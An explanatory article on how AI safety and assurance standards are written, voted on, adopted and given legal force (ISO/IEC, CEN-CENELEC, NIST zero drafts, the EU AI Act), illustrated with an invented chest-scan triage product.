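# Technical standards for AI safety and assurance: how they are written, tested against, adopted and paid for

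## What a technical standard is and what it means to conform to one

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements, test methods or definitions for repeated use and has been approved by a recognised body under an agreed procedure. Standards specify such things as screw threads and the strength of helmets, and in recent years the same bodies have begun to write them for artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work worldwide and publish their AI standards jointly under the label ISO/IEC. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, and IEEE, an association of engineers, has its own procedure. Their standards are meant to turn a general demand, such as "the system shall be robust", into something that a developer, a buyer and an inspector can each check and agree on.

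The chest-scan system is an invented product that a company sells to hospitals. It marks each new chest scan as urgent or not. Urgent scans go to the top of the radiologist's list, and the radiologist, not the system, makes the diagnosis. Still, if the system misses a collapsed lung, that scan waits behind routine ones, and if it marks half the scans as urgent, radiologists will stop paying attention to the marking.

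### What the document contains

ISO and IEC's drafting rules (ISO/IEC, 2021) require each of their standards to have a scope, a clause for normative references and a clause for definitions. The scope limits what a company can claim by conforming. If the scope is "software that ranks chest scans of adults", conforming to the standard shows nothing about scans of children. Normative references are other documents that the user must also follow, in whole or in part. If a reference is dated, only that edition applies.

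The rest of the text is either normative or informative. Normative parts contain the provisions, which include the requirements. Informative parts, such as the introduction, the notes and many annexes, help readers understand or apply the provisions, but conformity does not depend on them. Within the normative parts, the verb in each sentence determines how binding it is. The clauses below are invented examples.

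| Verb | What it expresses | A clause for the chest-scan system |
|---|---|---|
| shall | a requirement | The provider shall report the share of urgent scans that the system misses. |
| should | a recommendation | The provider should report that share separately for each make of scanner. |
| may | a permission | The provider may use scans of past patients in the test. |
| can | a possibility or capability | Portable scanners can produce blurred images. |

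If the system misses 4 percent of urgent scans overall but 15 percent on one old scanner, a company that reports only the overall figure still conforms, because the breakdown is listed under "should". The table omits "must" because ISO/IEC reserve it for constraints from outside the document, such as a law of nature, and IEEE's *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* also bars it from mandatory requirements. These distinctions are less clear to people who don't draft standards. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in the newsletter of a German body for occupational safety in standards, warned that judges and contractual partners could still expect a company to have known and observed content that a committee meant as optional. They advised committees to decide whether a requirement is necessary and, if it is not, to consider leaving it out.

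Whether there is anything to conform to also depends on the type of document. A Technical Report collects information, and the drafting rules don't allow it to contain requirements or even recommendations, so there is nothing in it to conform to. A Technical Specification may contain requirements, but ISO/IEC use that form when the subject is still developing or consensus is in doubt. The main ISO/IEC document on explainability, TS 6254, *Information technology* (2025), is a Technical Specification that offers guidance on methods.

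### Four kinds of standard

Terminology standards define terms for other documents to use. The basic one for AI is ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), better known by its number, 22989. It defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans have set, which covers the chest-scan system. Some of the narrower definitions matter more in practice. Test data is defined as having no overlap with training data, so a company that measures its miss rate on scans used to train the model is not using test data. "Ground truth" means the value in the label, with a note that the label need not match reality. If radiologists overlooked a collapsed lung and labelled the scan "not urgent", that label is the ground truth, and a system that correctly flags the scan as urgent will be scored as wrong.

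A management-process standard covers how an organisation assigns responsibility, keeps records, and reviews and corrects its work. For example, a company can use ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, to set up an AI management system. But a sound standard may still not be the one a company needs. According to the European Commission, the goals and definitions of 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, requires of providers, so the Commission has requested a separate European standard.

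Test-method standards describe how to obtain a result that another laboratory could reproduce. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), on the robustness of neural networks, distinguishes demonstrating that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions from proving it. Statistics can demonstrate this, but proof requires formal methods, which are mathematical arguments that cover every input within a stated range. For the chest-scan system, such a proof might establish that no change in brightness of up to 5 percent can turn an urgent flag on a given scan into a non-urgent one. A draft companion, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers statistical methods and explains that both approaches are useful because the space of possible inputs is often too large to explore exhaustively, and sampling reaches more of it. A test method yields a number or a proof, and somebody still has to decide whether the result is good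 enough.

A performance-threshold standard makes that decision. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, sketch one for clinical use. A model used in triage would have to reach a minimum sensitivity (the share of urgent cases it catches) and a minimum specificity (the share of non-urgent cases it leaves alone) at stated levels of prevalence (the share of all cases that are urgent), and its confidence estimates would have to stay accurate across demographic groups. The sketch is hypothetical and contains no figures, but it is right to include prevalence, because a system with the same sensitivity and specificity produces a larger share of false flags where urgent cases are rarer. If both scores are 90 percent and 50 of 1,000 scans are urgent, the system raises 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, so about one flag in three is correct. If only 10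 of the 1,000 are urgent, it raises 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, so one in twelve is correct.

### Process and outcome

A process requirement states what an organisation must do, for example, "The provider shall record every urgent scan that the system missed and review the record monthly." An outcome requirement states what the system must achieve, for example, "The system shall flag at least 95 of every 100 urgent scans in the test set." Here 95 is the acceptance criterion, the value a test result must meet for the system to pass. One type of requirement can be met without the other. A company can keep complete records of a system that misses too many urgent scans. A system can also pass the test and then fall below 95 a year later, when the hospital has replaced its scanners and nobody is recording the misses.

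Under ISO/IEC's general drafting rules, standards usually leave out the manufacturing process and rely on tests of the final product. There are exceptions, such as pressure vessels, whose manufacture may also need inspection. Horizontal standards, which cover AI in every sector, tend to specify processes instead. Bisconti and Galisai argue that they have to, because how much error is tolerable depends on the use. A miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be too high for diagnosis support. They propose that the horizontal standard set process duties and families of tests, and that a sectoral standard, written for one field such as medical devices, set the numerical thresholds. They seem right about thresholds, but where the sectoral standard does not yet exist, a company can conform to every available standard even though none of them limits how many scans its system may miss.

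### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", though the process can also show that they are not. The object assessed may be a product, process, person, organisation or claim, and the first thing to check on a certificate is which object it covers. A certificate for 42001 covers the company's management system, and an auditor can grant it without running the chest-scan system on any scans.

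The ISO/IEC 17000 vocabulary classifies checks by the checker's relation to the object being checked. A company testing its own system carries out a first-party check, even if it hires an outside consultant to do the work on its behalf and under its control. A hospital that tests the system on its own past scans before buying carries out a second-party check, because it has a user's interest in the result. A third-party check is done by a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the result. The vocabulary counts those who enforce consumer-protection law as representatives of users, so their checks are second-party. It also defines independence, which is freedom from another's control, separately from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A certifier that no provider controls may therefore still not be impartial, for example because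 it hopes for repeat business.

### When a standard has force

ISO/IEC's drafting rules state that a standard does not in itself oblige anyone to follow it, but that a law or a contract can create that obligation. If the hospital writes a standard into its purchase agreement, the company must meet every requirement that the standard words with "shall".

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the recognised European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that it is treated as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless the authorities prove otherwise. A provider that uses a different method has to defend it line by line, as Bisconti and Galisai put it. For the AI Act, JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN-CENELEC,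 is responsible for drafting the standards meant to give this presumption. The Commission's request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

### Five properties, one product

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. No product is free of all risk, so somebody has to judge whether the residual risk, the part that remains after the provider's protective measures, is acceptable. With the chest-scan system, the harm comes from delays in the queue, so the risk depends on how long a patient with a missed collapsed lung waits, and whether that is longer than without the system. The wait depends only partly on the model's accuracy. If radiologists get into the habit of leaving unflagged scans until morning, even a fairly accurate model can make the hospital less safe. Bisconti and Galisai say that the actual risk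 from AI components generally depends on how people interpret the output and how the workflow changes around it.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep its performance when inputs or conditions change, by accident or by attack. In this example, the system is robust if its miss rate stays the same when the hospital buys a new scanner, when patients are too ill to stand for the scan, or when somebody tampers with the image file. A system that misses 40 percent of urgent scans under every condition is robust, even though it performs badly.

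The terms for understanding a system are less settled. ISO/IEC TS 6254 notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term for the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for the system's behaviour. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, had taken a different wording from an earlier ISO standard, under which the system must "express important factors" behind its results in a way humans can understand. Suppose the chest-scan system shades the region of the image that weighed most in its decision. That arguably expresses an important factor. Whether it enables a radiologist to comprehend why the scan was flagged depends on the radiologist too, and only a test with radiologists could settle it. Here, explainability means the ability to give a person reasons for a particular output that fit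 the person's need.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model's inner workings produce its outputs. The nearest entry in ISO/IEC's final draft of TS 6254 is "intrinsic interpretability", which applies to a model whose criteria and decision process are intelligible in its structure or content. According to the draft, a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify, so access to the model is not enough. The chest-scan system is interpretable to the extent that an engineer who inspects the model can tell whether it responds to the collapsed lung itself or to, say, the drainage tube that doctors have already put in to treat it. A shaded region that covers both would satisfy the radiologist but would not show the engineer which one the model responds to.

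Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that others can check, that a system has a claimed property. It applies to claims about any of the other four. If the company states that its system misses no more than 5 percent of urgent scans, the hospital needs to know which scans were used, who labelled them, who ran the test and which version of the model was tested before it can believe the claim. The usual way to answer is with an assurance case, a structured argument that links the claim to its evidence. Bisconti and Galisai think assurance cases suit AI because, for many systems, there is no explanation of how the model works that engineers would accept as proof of safety. Confidence in those systems then has to come from tests, statistics and an argument that outsiders can challenge.

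## Choosing what to standardise, when, and in which body

Before anyone drafts a requirement, somebody has to propose a subject, judge that the time is right and pick a committee. Suppose several hospitals that use triage software like the chest-scan system want a common test for the share of urgent scans that a product misses, but companies still measure that share in different ways. The hospitals could propose a standard now or wait until the companies' methods converge. They could take the proposal to a worldwide committee, a European one or a group of companies.

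### Too early or too late

In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's agency for measurement and standards, published *U.S. Leadership in AI*, a plan for the government's work on AI standards. The plan argues that a standard written too early may rest on too little technical understanding and so impede innovation, while one written too late may fail because established technologies already have infrastructure and market power behind them. This passage names no standard that had either problem, so it doesn't show how common they are.

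NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) makes the case against standardising too early, warning that a standard that gets ahead of the science may prove "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". A premature standard can also be hard to undo. If the hospitals publish a test based on single images, laboratories will collect single images, companies will tune their products to them, and buyers will compare new results with old ones. Later products may read each scan alongside the patient's earlier scans. The test would miss much of what those products do, but everyone who had invested in it would have a reason to keep it.

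The argument for waiting is stronger for test methods than for terminology, because test methods are harder to change. ISO/IEC published its basic AI terminology, 22989, in 2022, shortly before chatbots made generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) widely known. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of slides from March 2026, lists an amendment on generative AI among current projects. The early vocabulary needed repair, but the committee did not have to start again. Changing a definition mostly means editing documents, whereas replacing a test method can mean relabelling thousands of scans and giving up comparison with earlier results.

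NIST reports that the companies, researchers and civil society groups it consults have repeatedly asked for AI standards to come quickly, to meet urgent needs and to stop governance frameworks from fragmenting. Without a common test, ten hospitals may write ten different tests, and a company selling to all of them has to run every one. Delay does more harm where a law already relies on standards. The European Commission had asked for the standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's national quality portal, still listed those on risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity as under development, so providers could not yet use them to get the presumption of conformity. Delay is less of a problem for a hospital buying software, which can write its own test into the contract, though a small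 hospital may not have the expertise.

The arguments for standardising early and for waiting both serve particular interests. In 2019 NIST advised US agencies to take part early because major decisions about scope and leadership are made at the start. That is good advice for anyone seeking influence, but it gives participants a reason to start projects whether or not the subject is ready. A company whose own method already dominates the market has a reason to delay a standard even when the subject is ready.

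The hospitals could also standardise in stages. They could agree on definitions now, collect existing test methods in a Technical Report, and wait for better evidence before setting an acceptable miss rate. ISO/IEC did something similar with the environmental effects of AI, publishing a Technical Report in 2025. However, buyers may mistake a partial document for a finished one.

### Signs that a subject is ready

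In its 2024 plan, NIST sorted subjects into three tiers using a qualitative judgement of need, urgency, technical maturity and the effect of global involvement.

| NIST's judgement | Examples |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology, testing methods and metrics, risk management, security and privacy, incident response |
| Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity | Energy use, conformity assessment, datasets for testing |
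| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Explainability and interpretability, arrangements for people and AI to make decisions together |

Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) reissued the plan with minor editorial changes, and NIST presented the same tiers again in March 2026. Apparently no subject had changed tier despite two years of rapid change in AI. For the chest-scan system, the bottom tier includes how radiologists act on the flags, which strongly affects safety.

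The ranking is a poor guide to any single test because it combines need with maturity. Testing methods are in the top tier, but NIST noted that parts of some top-tier subjects needed more study. A year later, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) left out specific methods because the field was "developing too rapidly". In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". The hospitals therefore need evidence about their own proposed test.

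Standardisation can start with terms. If five hospitals receive the same description of a product and disagree about what counts as a miss, the definition isn't ready. Terms in AI testing often fail this check. "Red teaming" roughly means looking for failures as an attacker would, but NIST considers its uses in AI inconsistent with one another and with its uses in other fields. Changing a label is less serious if the meaning stays the same. Executive Order 14434 has US agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", but *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health, uses the existing legal definition of AI under the new name.

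The next thing to look for is a test that several laboratories can repeat. Suppose three laboratories follow the hospitals' draft instructions, and each gathers 200 urgent scans from similar patients and runs the same version of the product. If the true miss rate is 5 percent, chance alone produces a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.015

Most results should then fall between about 2 and 8 percent. Results of 4, 5 and 7 percent would give no reason to doubt the instructions. Results of 3, 9 and 16 percent would suggest that the laboratories are choosing or labelling scans differently, in which case the draft would need more work.

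A repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. The hospitals want to reduce dangerous delays, so they need to know whether products with lower miss rates in the test also shorten waits for patients with urgent conditions. NIST warns that a system may do well in one evaluation but perform differently when people and organisations interact with it in other ways.

That last kind of evidence usually arrives only after products have been in use for some time, so a standard that waits for it is likely to be late. It seems reasonable to ask for less evidence from less demanding documents. A vocabulary needs only stable terms, while a test method also needs repeatability. A pass mark that a law will rely on should also have evidence linking the score to harm. This rule does not work when the harm could be catastrophic, because waiting for evidence from use would mean waiting for the catastrophe.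 A committee would then have to rely on simulations, near misses and expert judgement, and should say so openly.

### Which body to go to

The bodies differ in who can take part, how fast they work and what legal effect their documents have.

| Body | Who decides | Speed | Openness | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies, one vote each | Often two to three years | Experts join through a national body; most texts cost money | Voluntary, though world trade rules favour international standards as a basis for regulation |
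| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | National bodies from 34 European countries, with weighted final votes | Often two to three years, sometimes longer | Experts join mainly through a national body; most texts cost money | Presumption of conformity, if the Official Journal cites the standard |
| ETSI | Companies, agencies and research bodies that join directly | Can be quicker for technical specifications | Members pay a fee; finished texts are free | Can write harmonised standards, but the Commission's AI Act request went to CEN and CENELEC |
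| IEEE | Individuals or organisations, depending on the project | Up to four years before a project needs an extension | Individuals can join many working groups directly; most texts cost money | None by itself |
| China's national committees | Chinese agencies, companies and institutes, under the state standards administration | Months, if the government wants it | Public comment on drafts; limited foreign participation | Mandatory for "GB" standards, voluntary for "GB/T" |
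| Industry groups | Usually the member companies | Weeks or months | Varies by group | None, unless a contract or law refers to the document |

SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI, suits a subject that hospitals in many countries share. But its international reach makes agreement slow, and an international standard may not satisfy a regional law. JTC 21 is supposed to consider adopting SC 42's standards, but Portail Qualité says its purpose is primarily to support EU legislation, policies and values. These two aims can conflict, as they did when the Commission asked for a separate quality management standard alongside 42001.

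ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, lets companies join without going through a national body. Its AI work has concentrated on security against attack, and in 2025 it published a specification of baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI. ETSI would therefore suit a proposal about tampering with image files better than one about missed lungs. IEEE is easier for individual specialists to join, and has published a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems.

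A state can act quickly when it wants a standard. China put a draft standard on labelling AI-generated content out for comment in September 2024, issued the final text early in 2025 and made it mandatory from September 2025. In 2019 NIST criticised some governments, without naming any, for using centrally managed standards to support domestic industry at the expense of open markets. The US favours voluntary standards led by the private sector. This avoids one kind of government control, but companies that can afford to send people to meetings can still dominate.

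Industry groups can move faster because they need agreement from fewer people. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, publishes a benchmark that measures how often chatbots give hazardous answers, and companies can use it without waiting for countries to agree on a standard. NIST notes that technical protocols for AI agents, which carry out tasks through other software, also sometimes come from outside the formal bodies. But a group's members may leave out whatever their own products do badly, so buyers should ask who had a say in what was included.

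The hospitals might sensibly let an industry or clinical group try the test first, then take it to SC 42 or a medical-device committee once several laboratories have repeated it. If they want legal effect under the AI Act, they would also have to bring the result to the European committees. NIST found that competition between standards bodies in information technology had encouraged them to streamline their procedures. But competition also lets a proposer who meets resistance in one committee look for an easier one.

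### What the catalogues cover

In July 2026, according to Portail Qualité, SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 in development, and JTC 21 had 18 published and 35 in development. More than half of SC 42's catalogue and about two thirds of JTC 21's were therefore unfinished. Adding the catalogues together would be misleading because JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's documents, so some could be counted twice.

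The counts are also a poor guide to what a company has to achieve. Portail Qualité lists five major published documents from JTC 21, none of which sets a performance level for an AI system. Three are Technical Reports, which contain no requirements, and the other two cover the competence of professional AI ethicists and the quality management system that the AI Act requires.

Terminology, data quality and management systems are the best-covered subjects. SC 42 has published a series on data quality, a framework for the data life cycle, and requirements for the bodies that certify management systems. It also has a series on the robustness of neural networks and a taxonomy of transparency. The chest-scan company can use these to describe its product, look after its data and organise its staff.

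Much of the material needed for testing AI is still in draft. SC 42 is drafting a series on testing AI, as well as documents on performance measures for classification (sorting inputs into categories such as urgent and not urgent), human oversight, and functional safety, which concerns the hazards that arise when a system malfunctions. JTC 21 has a draft on evaluating computer vision. Most of the work on generative AI is also in draft, including guidance on its risks and the quality of its output.

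None of the major titles from either committee mentions AI agents or tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an attacker build a weapon. Broader documents on risk or testing may touch on these subjects, but a buyer would struggle to find a requirement to cite. The major titles also set no pass mark for a particular medical use, but horizontal standards usually don't.

### Drafting before a committee takes over: NIST's Zero Drafts

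In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", preliminary standards that give committees a more developed text to start from. NIST writes each draft with public input and then offers it to a standards body. It says it wants to speed up the work and bring in people who don't normally take part. These aims conflict, because more participants usually bring more disagreement. NIST tries to address this by hearing many of the objections before the formal process begins.

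NIST first proposes subjects and asks which to pursue and what each should cover. It then publishes a concept paper or outline, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it. For the pilot it proposed four subjects, all from the top tier of areas in its 2024 plan. It chose documentation and testing based on public input, and adjusted both to reduce overlap with existing projects. It may return to the other two, which were a map of the structures and roles in AI systems and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content.

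#### The 2025 outline on testing

The testing outline covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which NIST calls TEVV. NIST treats evaluation as the general term for determining how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, in which the evaluator follows a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Verification checks a product against its specification, and validation checks it against its intended use. A chest-scan system could pass verification by flagging 95 of every 100 urgent scans, as its specification requires, but fail validation because the hospital's night staff can't act on the flags.

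The planned standard would help organisations turn their objectives into requirements and choose suitable methods. NIST proposed to summarise the methods in an appendix rather than prescribe them. This lowers the risk of standardising a bad test, but two hospitals could follow the framework and still get results that cannot be compared. The outline would help the people designing the miss-rate test, but would be of little use to a buyer who wants a ready-made one. When NIST last updated its project page, on 30 July 2026, the testing work was still at the outline stage.

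NIST also drafts evaluation frameworks outside its zero drafts project, though they can look like part of it. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes one of these, the TEVV-Athlon, a four-stage method for building customised assessments. It was open for comment until 6 October 2026.

#### The 2026 draft on documentation

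The documentation project has got further, partly because NIST narrowed its scope. The original subject allowed for documentation of whole AI systems. NIST's outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (September 2025), proposed to cover only datasets and models. The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), kept that limit on the grounds that documentation practices for whole systems were less mature.

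The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, disputed the exclusion. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports the group's argument that many of the most significant risks come from interactions between components, and that several research frameworks for documenting systems already exist. The chest-scan system supports the first point, because if the hospital's queue software drops urgent flags, even a perfect description of the model won't reveal the fault. The second point is less decisive, because having several competing frameworks may also mean that nobody has agreed on one. NIST's exclusion is defensible if the work on systems follows soon. The July draft leaves that work for the future, which is part of what the group requested, but sets no date.

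The draft requires little, even within its narrower scope. Of the dataset template's seven main fields, one is required, two are recommended and four are optional. The required field must give enough detail for a reader to tell whether a given dataset is the one described. Evidence of the dataset's quality is optional, as is evidence of a model's performance in the companion template. The chest-scan company could therefore conform without publishing its miss rate or the results of any check on its labels. Any such information it did publish would have to go in the matching field, so the standard would make documents easier to compare but would not ensure that they were complete.

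Amironesei and Dunietz explain that the templates have to work in every context. A more detailed default profile adds recommendations and requirements, but organisations can modify or replace it. This flexibility will probably help the draft win committee approval. It also means a hospital should name the fields it wants filled in, not just ask for conformity.

The comments so far are mostly about making the documents usable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) supported the process and asked for practical, scalable guidance. *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society, calls for plain language, mock templates and trials outside the technology sector. A trial in which hospital buyers fill in and read the templates would be especially helpful, since agreement among commenters doesn't show that a document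 helps its readers.

#### The hand-over

NIST plans to submit each finished draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would have to propose it as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it. Other countries could then rewrite the text during the usual drafting and voting. NIST doesn't expect to maintain its own version afterwards. NIST said in the testing outline that it would have no more influence than a typical contributor to a national body.

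Amironesei and Dunietz call NIST "just one voice among many", though they expect it to contribute heavily. The phrase accurately describes NIST's formal powers but probably understates its practical influence, because whoever supplies the first full text decides which questions the committee begins with. If SC 42 starts from a template in which performance evidence is optional, a member who wants to make it compulsory will have to argue for the change.

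Comments on the documentation draft closed on 16 September 2026. NIST had said that the next revision might be the final one, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) adds that later comments could still inform NIST's contributions to the formal process. As of early December, NIST had not published a revised draft or the comments, or announced a hand-over to INCITS/AI. Meanwhile, on 24 November, it requested comments on a draft outside the Zero Drafts project, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring how much a system adds to what people can do.

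It is too soon to know whether the pilot saves time. NIST took 16 months to get from announcing the project to its first full draft, and the formal process has yet to begin. The early work will have been worthwhile if it helps SC 42 settle the text faster. If national bodies reopen the same arguments about scope and required fields, the project will have broadened participation but made the standard take longer to produce.

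## Taking a draft from proposal to publication

Suppose several laboratories have repeated the hospitals' miss-rate test with similar results, and the hospitals now want a formal standard. They hand over a proposal, which a committee rewrites, comments on and votes on over the next two or three years, and the hospitals may not like the result.

ISO and IEC committees now follow a single edition of their procedures. On 5 October 2026, it replaced a joint set of procedures and separate supplements from ISO, IEC and JTC 1, the joint committee that SC 42 belongs to, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026). The new edition, ISO/IEC (2026), divides standards development into preliminary, proposal, preparatory, committee, enquiry, approval and publication stages. CEN and CENELEC follow their own *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), but the sequence is much the same.

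### From proposal to committee draft

The hospitals would normally have to submit a proposal to SC 42 through their national standards body, which would put it to a ballot of the countries that participate in SC 42. Under ISO/IEC's general rule, two thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve the project, and four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also promise to provide experts. The second condition stops proposals that have wide support but too few people to work on them. ITS Standards' *How we work* describes a similar check at CEN, where the first stage establishes that there is a real need and that the resources are available.

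Each country decides its position in a national mirror committee, a group of local companies, researchers, agencies and others that follows the work of an international or European committee. Luxembourg's mirror committee for AI covers both SC 42 and JTC 21 and had 28 delegates in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. A chest-scan company based there could comment on both committees' drafts through this one group, but it would first have to persuade the other delegates. If they disagreed, Luxembourg could vote against the company's position.

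A working group then writes the text. In ISO/IEC groups, countries nominate the experts, but the experts give their own views. For the miss-rate test, they would have to settle which conditions count as urgent, who labels the scans and what to do when two radiologists disagree. The group's convenor decides when the members agree enough to pass the draft on.

In the next stage, the committee stage, countries comment officially for the first time. SC 42's leadership judges whether there is still a consensus after the comments, and a two-thirds majority can settle doubtful cases. JTC 21 can hold internal ballots to check for consensus. It held two in June 2025 on draft standards for the AI Act, and CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that both drew a substantial number of comments. Dealing with disagreements at this stage takes less work than dealing with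 them in a public enquiry, though it doesn't always prevent a failed vote later.

### Consensus without unanimity

CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines unanimity as the absence of negative votes. Consensus is weaker and requires general agreement, with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned, reached through a process that tries to take everyone's views into account.

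Suppose Denmark objects that the miss-rate test ignores portable scanners. The committee has to consider the objection and try to meet it. If it adds a clause on portable scanners and Denmark still votes no because it wanted a longer one, the committee can reasonably claim consensus. It would have a weaker claim if hospitals in eight countries kept objecting that the test leaves out their sickest patients, even if the other countries could outvote those eight.

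The words "sustained", "substantial" and "important" leave much to the meeting chair's judgement. The later votes limit that discretion because they produce a count, which the chair can't reinterpret.

### Enquiry, comments and the final vote

The public enquiry usually lasts about three months. Each national body collects comments from anyone in its country who is interested, then casts the country's vote.

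An ISO/IEC enquiry draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons don't count. The second condition can be harder to meet. If 30 participating members vote on the miss-rate test, 21 in favour and nine against, the draft meets the first condition with 70 percent approval but fails the second because 30 percent of the votes are negative. If ten countries that only observe the committee also vote yes, the negative share falls to 9 out of 40, or 22.5 percent, and the draft passes.

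CEN and CENELEC require at least 55 percent of the members voting to be in favour, and the countries in favour must hold at least 65 percent of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions again don't count. These figures and ISO/IEC's are long-standing, but ISO/IEC's single edition has been in force for only two months, so anyone planning a ballot should check the current rules.

Since July 2023, when a change in EU law took effect, only national bodies from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) have made the decisions on work requested by the European Commission (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). That leaves 29 of the 34 countries with members in CEN and CENELEC. The United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye, Serbia and North Macedonia can contribute to the AI Act standards but can't decide whether to adopt them. Germany, France and Italy have about 46 percent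 of the 29 countries' population, so a draft would fail if those three voted against it, even if the other 26 voted for it.

The committee must then answer the comments. In JTC 21 the project editor proposes a resolution for each comment, and members who disagree can ask the committee to reconsider it. Only those requests need much meeting time. This is efficient but favours members who can read hundreds of proposed resolutions in the few weeks allowed. A hospital physicist who comments in the evenings may miss the deadline for requesting reconsideration.

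The revised text goes to a final vote, which ISO/IEC call approval and CEN and CENELEC call the Formal Vote. It is decided by the same kind of count. Members can no longer negotiate the wording, because CEN allows no technical changes between the Formal Vote and publication. The bodies can skip this vote in some cases. For example, ISO/IEC can publish directly if the enquiry succeeds and the committee makes no technical changes afterwards.

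A country may ignore an ISO/IEC standard that it voted for, but when CEN or CENELEC publishes a European Standard, every member, including those that voted against it, must adopt it as an identical national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. *How are standards drafted*, a guide from the small-business association SBS, adds that the committee must review the standard within five years.

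### Adopting international standards in Europe

CEN and CENELEC have agreements with ISO and IEC that let them develop a single text together, with one committee in the lead and votes at both the European and international levels. SC 42 is leading such a project on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce, said that the text could support at least part of the AI Act's record-keeping duty if the Commission assessed it positively.

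CEN and CENELEC can also adopt an international standard after ISO and IEC have published it. They put ISO/IEC 42001 to an enquiry that ran until 12 February 2026, but the standard meant for the AI Act is EN 18286, a separate quality management standard that the Commission requested. The prefix "EN" shows only that the European bodies adopted the text, so a company could hold a certificate for an EN standard and still have no presumption of conformity with the Act.

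Parallel development saves experts from arguing the same points twice. But if countries outside Europe refused a clause that the AI Act needed, JTC 21 would have to add its own material or write a separate standard.

### Checking a draft against the law

A harmonised standard needs the Commission's approval as well as the members' votes. The Commission pays outside specialists, usually called HAS consultants (for "harmonised standards"), to compare a draft with the Commission's request and the law. They check, for example, whether an annex correctly matches the draft's clauses to the legal requirements they are meant to cover. They also look for undated references to other documents, because a later edition of such a document could change what companies have to do, and the Commission would have given legal effect to text it never saw. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 avoided this problem by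 having no normative references.

The consultants only advise. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard itself and, if the assessment is positive, adopts a decision to publish the reference in the Official Journal. For the AI Act, it also got involved much earlier. JTC 21's secretariat said in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) that the Commission's AI Office takes part in the working groups and continually assesses whether the drafts meet the request. The Commission also reviewed several drafts before they went to enquiry.

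An early check is sensible because it can keep a committee from spending three years on a text that the Commission then refuses to cite. But it delays the draft's release to the public, and outsiders can't easily tell which changes came from the committee and which from the Commission. Projects in progress are confidential. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness.

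### EN 18286, from request to legal effect

EN 18286, for providers of high-risk systems, is the first standard to complete this process for the AI Act. The Commission made its original request, M/593, in May 2023, 14 months before the Act appeared in the Official Journal. No draft was ready for public consultation by the April 2025 deadline, and in the second quarter of 2025 the Commission amended the request through M/613 and moved the deadline to August 2026.

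The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to a Commission page preserved by Longterm Wiki, and closed at the end of January 2026. The draft failed, and ETUC reports that it fell short on both the number of members in favour and the population they represented, so the opposition wasn't confined to a few populous countries.

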